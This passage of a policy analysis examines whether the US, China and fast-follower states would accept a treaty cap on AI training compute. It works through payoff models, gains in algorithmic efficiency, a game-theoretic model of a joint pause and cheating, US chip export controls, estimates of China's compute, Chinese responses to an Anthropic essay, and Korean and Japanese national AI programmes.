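|---|---|---|
| Cut in the strongest model, in factors of ten | 1.48 | 0.30 |
| Leading state's payoff | −0.72 | 0.04 |
| Near rival's payoff | 0.26 | −0.42 |
| Fast follower's payoff | 0.73 | −0.03 |

The leader now slightly prefers the cap to no treaty, while the two lagging states prefer no treaty. The cap has also lost four-fifths of its effect on the strongest model. A leader that suddenly favors a cap might therefore have found a way around it.

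### Substitutes for training compute

AI developers can improve a model without a larger training run in several ways, such as finding better algorithms. In the example, the leader would need methods that make a 10^25 run about as useful as a run 15 times larger. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, developing those methods would take about two and a half years.

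Another route is to train a model more after pre-training, which probably explains why OpenAI's o1 outscored GPT-4o even though both had the same pre-training loss. A treaty using Heim and Koessler's definition, which covers only pre-training, would let a developer expand its later training freely. Aguirre's definition would close most of that gap.

Developers can also let a finished model work on a problem for longer, or have many copies work on it together. A limit on training does not restrict this, however broadly it defines training. Running models this way takes a lot of chips, so it should favour the United States over China, which has far fewer.

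Better algorithms are a less reliable advantage for the leader. A new method can spread through published papers, departing employees or theft, and followers can copy some abilities by distillation. A country short of chips also has more reason to look for efficient methods, so it might adapt to a cap better than the leader does, and the 80% and 20% in the example could be the wrong way round. Copying helped less in nuclear testing, because a new nuclear power had to dig its own tunnels even if it knew exactly how others had dug theirs.

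The substitutes also affect bystanders differently. Underground tests released far less fallout than the tests they replaced, so people were safer even though the arms race continued. The danger from a powerful AI model depends mostly on what it can do, so a developer that reaches the same abilities with less training compute has not made the model safer. The model may even be more dangerous if Kaplan is right that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards riskier reinforcement learning.

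## Would a threshold freeze the leader's lead?

A cap would limit how large a model the leading state could train, which could remove its lead in the size of training runs. The state could still lead in the capability of its models and in the economic and military use it makes of them, by using better methods and running its models on more chips.

### What a cap would equalise

In the payoff example, a cap at or below 6 × 10^25 FLOP removes the leader's fivefold advantage in training compute over the near rival.

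To estimate what that advantage is worth, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a useful scale. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models have gained about 0.55 a year. They relate the score to compute as follows:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

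Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. With the average k of 0.168, five times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27, which is about six months of progress at the frontier.

If the leader's algorithms are also a year ahead, its lead grows by roughly 0.30, to 0.57 without a treaty and 0.30 under the cap. Over half of the capability gap therefore remains under the cap, even though both sides' training runs are the same size.

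Outsiders may also underestimate the gap. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has three unreleased models, and the one from November 2026 scores well above its best public model. Negotiators who compared only public models would miss this part of the lead, and the leader might keep it if the treaty exempted existing models.

The gap between the two states' use of AI could even grow, because chips that a developer no longer needs for training can run finished models for customers instead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes making this shift deliberately. In its example, a company cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 64% to 19%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. A state with many more chips than its rival could expand its use of AI much further this way.

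However, some military uses need few chips. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a handful. A government with a strong model can therefore use it for a few important tasks without a large data centre.

China may also be ahead in some kinds of use. According to a Brookings podcast, the United States leads in large models and commercial software, while China leads in physical AI, which includes robots. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on frontier capability, and China on wide adoption and on building AI into physical systems. If these broad judgements are right, a cap would restrict the activity on which the United States has bet more heavily.

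### How better algorithms loosen a fixed limit

Even under a cap that every state obeys, models keep improving as algorithms become more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimate the rate from the yearly rise in b, which was 0.297 among the most capable models. Dividing by k gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability:

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A year later, a run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore achieve what takes 6 × 10^26 FLOP now. To hold capability constant, negotiators would have to divide the cap by six every year. The table shows how much the result depends on the rate. MIRI cites the threefold rate, and Ho and colleagues get the twentyfold rate from a single family of Meta's models.

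| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^26 FLOP is worth after one year | What it is worth after two years | Cap that would hold capability constant after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 20-fold | 2 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It relies on three families of models to estimate k, and the plausible range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

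It may also be too high for a world with a cap. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help more as training runs grow. In his hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10^25. If a treaty stopped runs from growing, developers would miss the gains that appear only at larger scales. Ho and colleagues assumed equal gains at every scale because they lacked the data to test this.

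However, AI systems now do part of the research. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic expects this to speed up progress even if training runs stay the same size, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent improvement in capability to algorithms but still considers compute an important basis for research.

At the central estimate, algorithms alone would add about 0.30 a year to the capability score, compared with 0.55 when compute grows too, so a fixed cap would slow frontier progress by a little under half. Barnett concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and restrict research that makes models more capable in general. He thinks they would need some research limits to restrain progress for more than a few months.

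Such limits would be hard to verify. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, and because there are few of them, a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme unnoticed. But this monitoring would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research without them.

### Who benefits from better algorithms?

If each developer keeps its methods secret, a cap can widen the capability gap. Suppose the leader's efficiency grows sixfold a year and the near rival's grows threefold. The leader's efficiency advantage then doubles every year, which adds 0.168 × ln(2), or about 0.12, to its capability lead each year.

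Some evidence suggests that methods differ between companies and that companies guard them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic cannot see their data. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding details that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

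A leader's stronger models may also help it find the next improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that developers increasingly use AI systems to build their successors. Under a cap, the leader could move the chips it no longer needs for large training runs to this kind of research.

If developers publish their methods, the near rival gets the same gains after a short delay, and the gap in algorithms shrinks. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, would make research transparent in this way. Publication would reassure a lagging state, but it would also help anyone training in secret, so backslashN's worry about unmonitored clusters applies to this plan. The plan assumes that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to use the published methods.

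Distillation gives followers a third way to benefit. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by training on its models' outputs without permission. Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, so it had a reason to stress the problem. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data, so the sixfold estimate does not cover this route.

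A leader can make distillation harder by keeping its best models private, but it then loses the income from selling them. Distillation is also more useful for approaching a stronger model than for passing it.

### Why a paused leader stays ahead for longer than expected

The economist Li Gan built a model around this last point in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A follower advances in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

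Each month, the follower closes a share δ of the capability gap between the two countries through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge. If the leader halts, diffusion narrows the gap quickly at first. But as the gap shrinks, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and has to close the rest mostly through its own research.

If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, and the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

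T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G / a

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, measured at the moment of the halt. Suppose u is 3.9, so that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's initial progress, and the diffusion rate δ is 13.2% a month. Then the catch-up time T is ln(4.9) / 0.132, or about 12 months, even though the follower was only six months behind.

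In Gan's full version, progress also accelerates because better models speed up research and each country's compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds the same growth in Anthropic's spending and threefold growth at OpenAI, although a company's spending is only a rough guide to a country's stock of chips. With both accelerations, δ is 10.6% and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

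The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project's judgements, then worked out how much diffusion they imply. The real lag may be shorter. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, as putting China "maybe" three to six months behind. If the lag is three months and diffusion still supplies 80% of China's progress, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of six months.

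### How long could a joint pause last?

Gan then asks when two countries would agree to a joint pause and keep to it. Under the pause, both would stop making their models more capable but continue safety research, so the capability gap would stay fixed if both complied. This is stricter than a cap, which would let them improve their algorithms.

Each country would still be tempted to advance in secret. Gan values survival at 1 and control over the technology at 4. The countries share control equally unless one gets away with cheating. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

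| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 for each |
| Both countries race | 1.0 for each |
| One country advances and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 for the cheater, 0.6 for the other |

If monitors detect a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only 1.0, instead of the 3.2 it would get undetected. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the cheater's expected payoff to about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), which is what it would get by keeping to the pause. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a pause compared with a race.

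Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The other country has less time to detect it, and monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive. With the cost that Gan assumes, the pause is worth keeping only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up, which stops being true after 18.9 months.

| Months since the pause began | Months the follower would need to catch up | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Better than racing? |
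|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

Some changes extend the pause. If the treaty commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, and monitors can verify this, the risk of catastrophe during the pause falls from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth more to both states and lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up.

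Other changes shorten cooperation or prevent it. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after detecting cheating, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. With monitoring at its original cost, they also never agree if the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. The follower would then catch up in 4.4 months, because it does not slow down as the gap closes.

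These dates illustrate how the parts of the problem interact, but they do not predict how long a real treaty would last. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for the values assigned to survival and control. The results also change a great deal with the risk of catastrophe. When Gan uses the risks from the simulation of AI development, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than start racing again. The follower would know this, so the threat of a restart would not deter it from cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat believable, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive.

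### When each side is right to be afraid

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell traced some wars to a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a peaceful deal to a fight, but if power is shifting, the rising state cannot bind itself to keep the deal once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has the advantage.

Suppose a leader that races now expects to end up with 70% of the control over AI, leaving its rival 30%, and the race harms each state by the equivalent of 10%. Racing then gives the leader a net 60% and the follower a net 20%. If the leader signs a treaty and the follower catches up, the leader expects to get 50%, so it prefers to race. Both states would do better under a treaty that left the leader 65% and the follower 35%. The follower could promise this split, but once it had caught up it could demand half, so the leader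 has no reason to believe the promise.

In Powell's theory, power visibly shifts from one state to the other. Gan points out that during a pause the visible gap stays the same while the time a follower would need to close it keeps shrinking. In the second year, a leader could look as safe as on the first day but have less than half as long to respond to cheating.

The leader's fear is justified if its rival could catch up before monitors noticed and the leader restarted, and if a short lead would bring a lasting advantage. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first, 39.6 months after the pause began. This leader has little to fear if all that matters is who reaches that stage first, but its fear is reasonable if the rival could use a few months in front to disable its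 computer networks.

If both sides obey a cap, the leader has less reason to worry about being overtaken. A rival can catch up by learning the leader's methods, but it needs better methods to pull ahead.

Lagging states fear that they will never be allowed to catch up. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They are American commentators and cannot speak for the Chinese government, but Chinese officials have made similar complaints about American policy.

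A joint pause like Gan's would clearly freeze the leader's lead for as long as both states comply, and a pause with no end date would make the lead permanent. Under a cap, the effect on the lead depends mostly on how knowledge spreads. A follower can close much of the capability gap if the leader's methods reach it within a few months. But if the leader keeps its methods secret and improves them faster than the follower improves its own, the follower can fall further behind while fully complying.

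Both fears can be justified at once, because the leader worries about what happens if its rival cheats, while the follower worries about what happens if everyone complies. A treaty term that reassures one side can therefore alarm the other. For example, a limit on new chips would stop secret programmes from speeding up, so the leader in Gan's model would keep at least its original 12 months to respond. But the limit would also hold China to roughly its current, much smaller share of the world's frontier chips.

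## How do US chip export controls shape what China wants?

American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent, which makes it harder for them to train large models. A treaty cap set near the largest models China can train now would constrain China little and the United States a great deal, so Beijing might be expected to propose one, though there is no public sign that it has.

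### The controls in December 2026

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules many times. In April 2025 it banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier limits, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

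US policy had loosened by January 2026, when the Federal Register (2026) published conditions for licensed exports of advanced chips. An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, and applicants must list any remote users in China and several other countries. In May, guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that exporters still needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China.

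These rules covered the sale of chips but not their rental, so a Chinese developer could train a model in a Malaysian data centre on chips it could not lawfully import. A new rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned customers, and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*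 (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has roughly 15,800 units at 16 bits, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 50% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take a month to perform 10^24 FLOP and about ten months to reach 10^25.

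China therefore already faces something like a licensing trigger, with its rival as the licensing authority. The trigger applies to chip suppliers, though, so a Chinese company that trains on Chinese chips needs nobody's approval. The US rule openly aims to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

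### How much computing power does China have?

Nobody outside China knows precisely how much computing power it has, and the estimates disagree partly because they count different things. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two calculations. One adds up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and gets the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s. The other estimates how much computing China's AI industry needs for the work it does, and gets 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share results until both had finished, but the author concedes that they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

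Both totals are more than twice the 1.12 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China, probably because they include more smuggled and rented chips. Smuggling alone could explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around two million.

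*No Red Flags*, an analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, suggests a figure near the top of that range. It reports that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 amounted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million.

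Nanos and his co-authors draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped. Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But servers from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which they consider too much for anything but AI hardware.

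Rented computing is even harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, which mostly shows how little anyone outside the cloud companies knows. The new rule should reduce the amount China rents. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, but note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

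The United States has much more AI computing power than China on any of these estimates. Five US companies own over 70% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. OpenAI alone had more than half as much computing power in 2025 as ChinaTalk estimates for all of China.

The gap in capability looks smaller. In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, put the best American systems "at least several months" ahead. The 2026 Stanford AI Index, cited by Qi in the Global Times, found a difference of only 2.7% between the two countries' best models. Both findings can be true, since a few points on a test can take months to gain. Both also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic attributes China's closeness to talented researchers, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation, and argues that China would fall behind if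 Washington cut off the chips and stopped the distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument because its models compete with Chinese ones.

### Why not ask for a low cap?

In the payoff example, the near rival does best with a cap of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of its own largest planned run. It gains 0.49 from that cap, and the leader loses the same amount. If chip controls reduce the size of a state's largest planned run, they should also lower the cap it prefers.

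However, a chip shortage does not limit the size of a single training run the way a cap does. The 100,000 H100s that could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days are less than 4% of the Chinese total in ChinaTalk's estimates. If a Chinese developer could gather that many chips in one place, it could train a larger model than the near rival's in the example. It would have fewer chips left for experiments and for serving customers, but it might well accept that for one important model. China may therefore be able to train larger models than its total stock of chips suggests, and a cap at 6 × 10^25 FLOP might already restrict it.

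A treaty would also last for years, and China's chip supply could change a great deal in that time. The table uses the original weights and shows what the near rival would gain from a fixed cap at 6 × 10^25 if the leader's plans grow fourfold a year and the rival's grow at different rates.

| Years after the cap takes effect | Rival's plans double each year | Rival's plans grow fourfold | Rival's plans grow eightfold |
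|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.47 |

If chips stay scarce and the rival's plans only double each year, the cap becomes more valuable to the rival over time because it holds the leader back more and more. If the rival's plans grow eightfold each year, the cap is almost worthless to it after one year and harmful after two. China's attitude to a cap should therefore depend heavily on what it expects from its own chip industry.

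The available forecasts support the first column. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Nvidia's output doubles in that time, Huawei's would not grow. A government that believed this forecast would have reason to ask for a low cap now. Beijing may be more hopeful about its chipmakers, in which it has invested heavily, or it may expect to keep getting American chips by other routes. An enforced cap would also shrink the future market for Chinese chipmakers.

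Inspection gives China another reason to hesitate. Inspectors who check training runs would need to know which chips are where. If Epoch AI's median is right, about a third of the chips they found in China would be contraband, and the inspectors' records could help American investigators trace the suppliers. This is an inference from the numbers; no Chinese official has given it as a reason. The November rule could make the problem worse. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese companies may move training back to China and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn about training runs in China than in a country like Malaysia.

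China regards the export controls as illegitimate and might compare a treaty with a world without them. The payoff formula instead compares the treaty with the world as it is, including the controls. Suppose that, with free access to chips, the near rival would plan a run of 3 × 10^26, as large as the leader's. A cap at 6 × 10^25 would then cut both states' runs equally, and the near rival's payoff would fall from 0.49 to −0.21. Supporters and critics of the 1972 missile freeze similarly disagreed over what to compare it with.

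This way of counting makes sense if China hopes to trade its signature for access to chips. It makes little sense if the controls will stay whatever China does, because refusing the cap would not bring the chips back. With the controls still in force, a cap would make China equal in training but not in the chips it has for running models.

Finally, China may be less worried about AI's risks. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Speed up their pace’* that Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones describe and should build faster. Xu has a commercial interest in this advice, because Huawei sells the chips they would use. But a government that shared his view would have a low safety weight in the payoff formula and little reason to accept any cap below its own plans.

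### The dispute over Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026, the head of Anthropic called for both slower improvement in AI models and tighter controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that this would gain time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI".

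Stan reported that Amodei wanted Washington to end sales of powerful chips to China, withhold chipmaking equipment, and stop smuggling and remote access. Two months later, the US government restricted remote access. In his November essay, Amodei still paired talks with China with "holding the line on export controls".

Two Chinese ministries responded. The commerce ministry said the essay confirmed that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI", and Stan observed that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The foreign ministry was milder. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) quotes its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance. He called for open and inclusive development. In these quoted statements, neither ministry rejected limits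 on training as such, and Amodei had not proposed a numerical limit.

State media went further than the ministries. Global Times concluded that the American executives had an "ulterior motive" of keeping their dominance of the market. It pointed out that Anthropic was buying huge amounts of computing power and preparing to sell shares while calling for a slowdown. A state newspaper's editorials help show what Beijing wants people to hear, but they do not commit the government to a negotiating position.

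Liu Dian of Fudan University told the paper that stricter testing and outside audits would slow newcomers more than established companies, which can absorb the cost. His point applies to a licensing trigger. The earlier example assumed that a review lowers every state's payoff by the same 0.2. If it lowers the near rival's payoff by 0.4 instead, a trigger at 10^25 changes from a gain of 0.05 for that rival to a loss of 0.15. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi, offered the simpler explanation that a leader struggling to keep its lead would like its competitors to slow down.

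Xiang Ligang, another telecoms commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to contain China and have its cooperation at the same time. Beijing made a similar complaint about the 1963 test ban. The paper chose whom to interview, so the agreement among its experts is weak evidence about the range of opinion in China.

Their suspicion had some basis in what Anthropic had written. In *2028*, published four months earlier, Anthropic had argued that with tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". In the paper's preferred scenario for 2028, China matches that year's best American models only in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic does not speak for the US government, but the stated purpose of the November rule is close to what the company wanted. A Chinese negotiator who read both documents would have good reason to ask whether an American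 offer of a joint limit was meant to restrain both countries or only China. Anthropic could reply that it never hid its aim, and that wanting to stay ahead does not make its warnings about AI false.

### What Chinese advisers would limit

A forum in Hong Kong on 2 December showed more clearly what some influential Chinese experts might accept. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told the audience that "development is paramount", according to a South China Morning Post account relayed by Kanchwala (2026) in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that he opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another".

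Gao did support limits on systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of progress, but also called for a law requiring companies to report accidents. He compared AI to civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules.

These men advise the government but do not speak for it. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), the report from China's main state news agency, covers the opening speeches on cooperation and governance but omits the argument about slowing down. Beijing therefore did not use the agency to present their remarks as an official answer.

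Gao wants limits based on what a system can do, whereas a compute threshold is based on how much computation was used to train it. A government that followed his advice would probably reject a cap on training compute but might accept a ban on certain abilities. Such a ban would probably be hard to apply in advance. Another speaker, Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, warned that developers may not know beforehand when a model will cross its limits. MIRI's case for limiting compute instead rests on the same difficulty. Xue did not draw that conclusion, but an American negotiator could cite his concern to argue for a compute threshold.

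None of these experts came closer to favouring a treaty threshold than supporting narrow limits and mandatory reporting, and none suggested a figure. There may be more support in private. Anthropic, which has no reason to flatter China's record, writes that a growing number of researchers in Chinese laboratories and policy institutes worry about safety. It adds that their concern has not changed company practice much, since only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025.

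### Does an American lead make agreement easier?

Anthropic argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead. If the two countries are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead removes some of that pressure. It also gives Washington something to bargain with, since China would want access to American technology. In Gan's model, a leader with a longer lead has more time to respond if its rival cheats, which supports part of Anthropic's argument.

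In the payoff example, the leader loses 0.49 from a cap equal to the rival's planned run when its own planned run is five times larger, and 1.19 when it is fifty times larger. This suggests that the further ahead the leader is, the more it loses from the kind of cap its rival would accept. A leader might be secure enough to limit its runs and still see no reason to agree to do so.

A contributor to the Cairo Review argued the opposite in 2025. He wrote that chip controls had blocked progress towards an international safety regime, because no rules can work globally without Chinese companies and the Chinese government, and neither will join an effort led by a country that is trying to hold them back. In February of that year, he attended a closed meeting in Paris where China introduced its own network of AI safety organisations, which he took as a sign of interest in cooperation. He also recalled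 that Amodei himself had warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes.

The controls have damaged trust between the US and China beyond AI. China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, and the writer feared that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, if it thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. He was arguing for a change of policy, so he gave less attention to the possibility that China would have resisted outside limits on its AI even without the controls.

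The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The two governments agreed to talk about AI after almost four years of controls, so the controls do not rule out all cooperation, but what they agreed to required very little trust. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University as saying that an incident alert system needs only an admission that both sides are vulnerable. A compute cap would require each government to believe that the other was not training in secret.

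### The official talks

President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

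The leaders confirmed both ideas at their summit in Washington later that week. According to the White House fact sheet, the two countries would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and open a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The fact sheet, which uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" for AI, does not define an incident. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details but also mentioned a dialogue in November (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

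No published account of these meetings mentions compute thresholds, and the American side discouraged hopes of anything so ambitious. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and a treaty with a licensing body would be global governance. China's reluctance is therefore only part of the obstacle, and the United States might well have refused a Chinese proposal for a low cap.

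The November round may not have happened. Kanchwala writes that Bessent and He did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel is unclear. Officials could have met elsewhere without announcing it. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026), the new export rule came out as Trump was preparing for talks with Xi in Asia. The timing could have harmed the talks, but there is no public evidence that it did.

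Even a working channel might achieve little. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Gong suggested at the Hong Kong forum that the two governments begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. They have not visibly started on this, though it is a much smaller task than agreeing on a cap.

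## Where would fast followers with national AI programmes want the line?

No fast follower has publicly proposed a treaty threshold either, but several have published budgets and chip counts for their national programmes. From these figures we can roughly estimate the largest model each could train in the next two years, and so which caps would constrain it. By late 2028, a cap at 10^25 FLOP would probably constrain all four cases below, one at 10^26 might constrain some, and one at 10^27 would probably constrain none.

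### Four national programmes

South Korea launched a competition to build national models in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In October 2026 the government announced a second, much larger project to compete with the best Chinese open models. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, of which 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Companies that join must match the public money. The government expects to choose them around February 2027 (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*) and to start work in March (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

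The largest model from the Korean competition so far is K-EXAONE 2.0, from LG AI Research. It has 750 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to 서 (2026), in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, gives the standard approximation for turning such figures into compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

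The same paper lists 15 trillion tokens for one of Meta's Llama models and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. If LG's total was in that range, training K-EXAONE 2.0 took between 3.3 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have needed 45 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Japan's main effort is Noetra, a venture with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Noetra wants to build models that control robots and run factories, transport and energy systems, so it has less need than South Korea to match the best chatbots. An older Japanese research model, LLM-jp-3, had 172 billion parameters and was trained on 2.1 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

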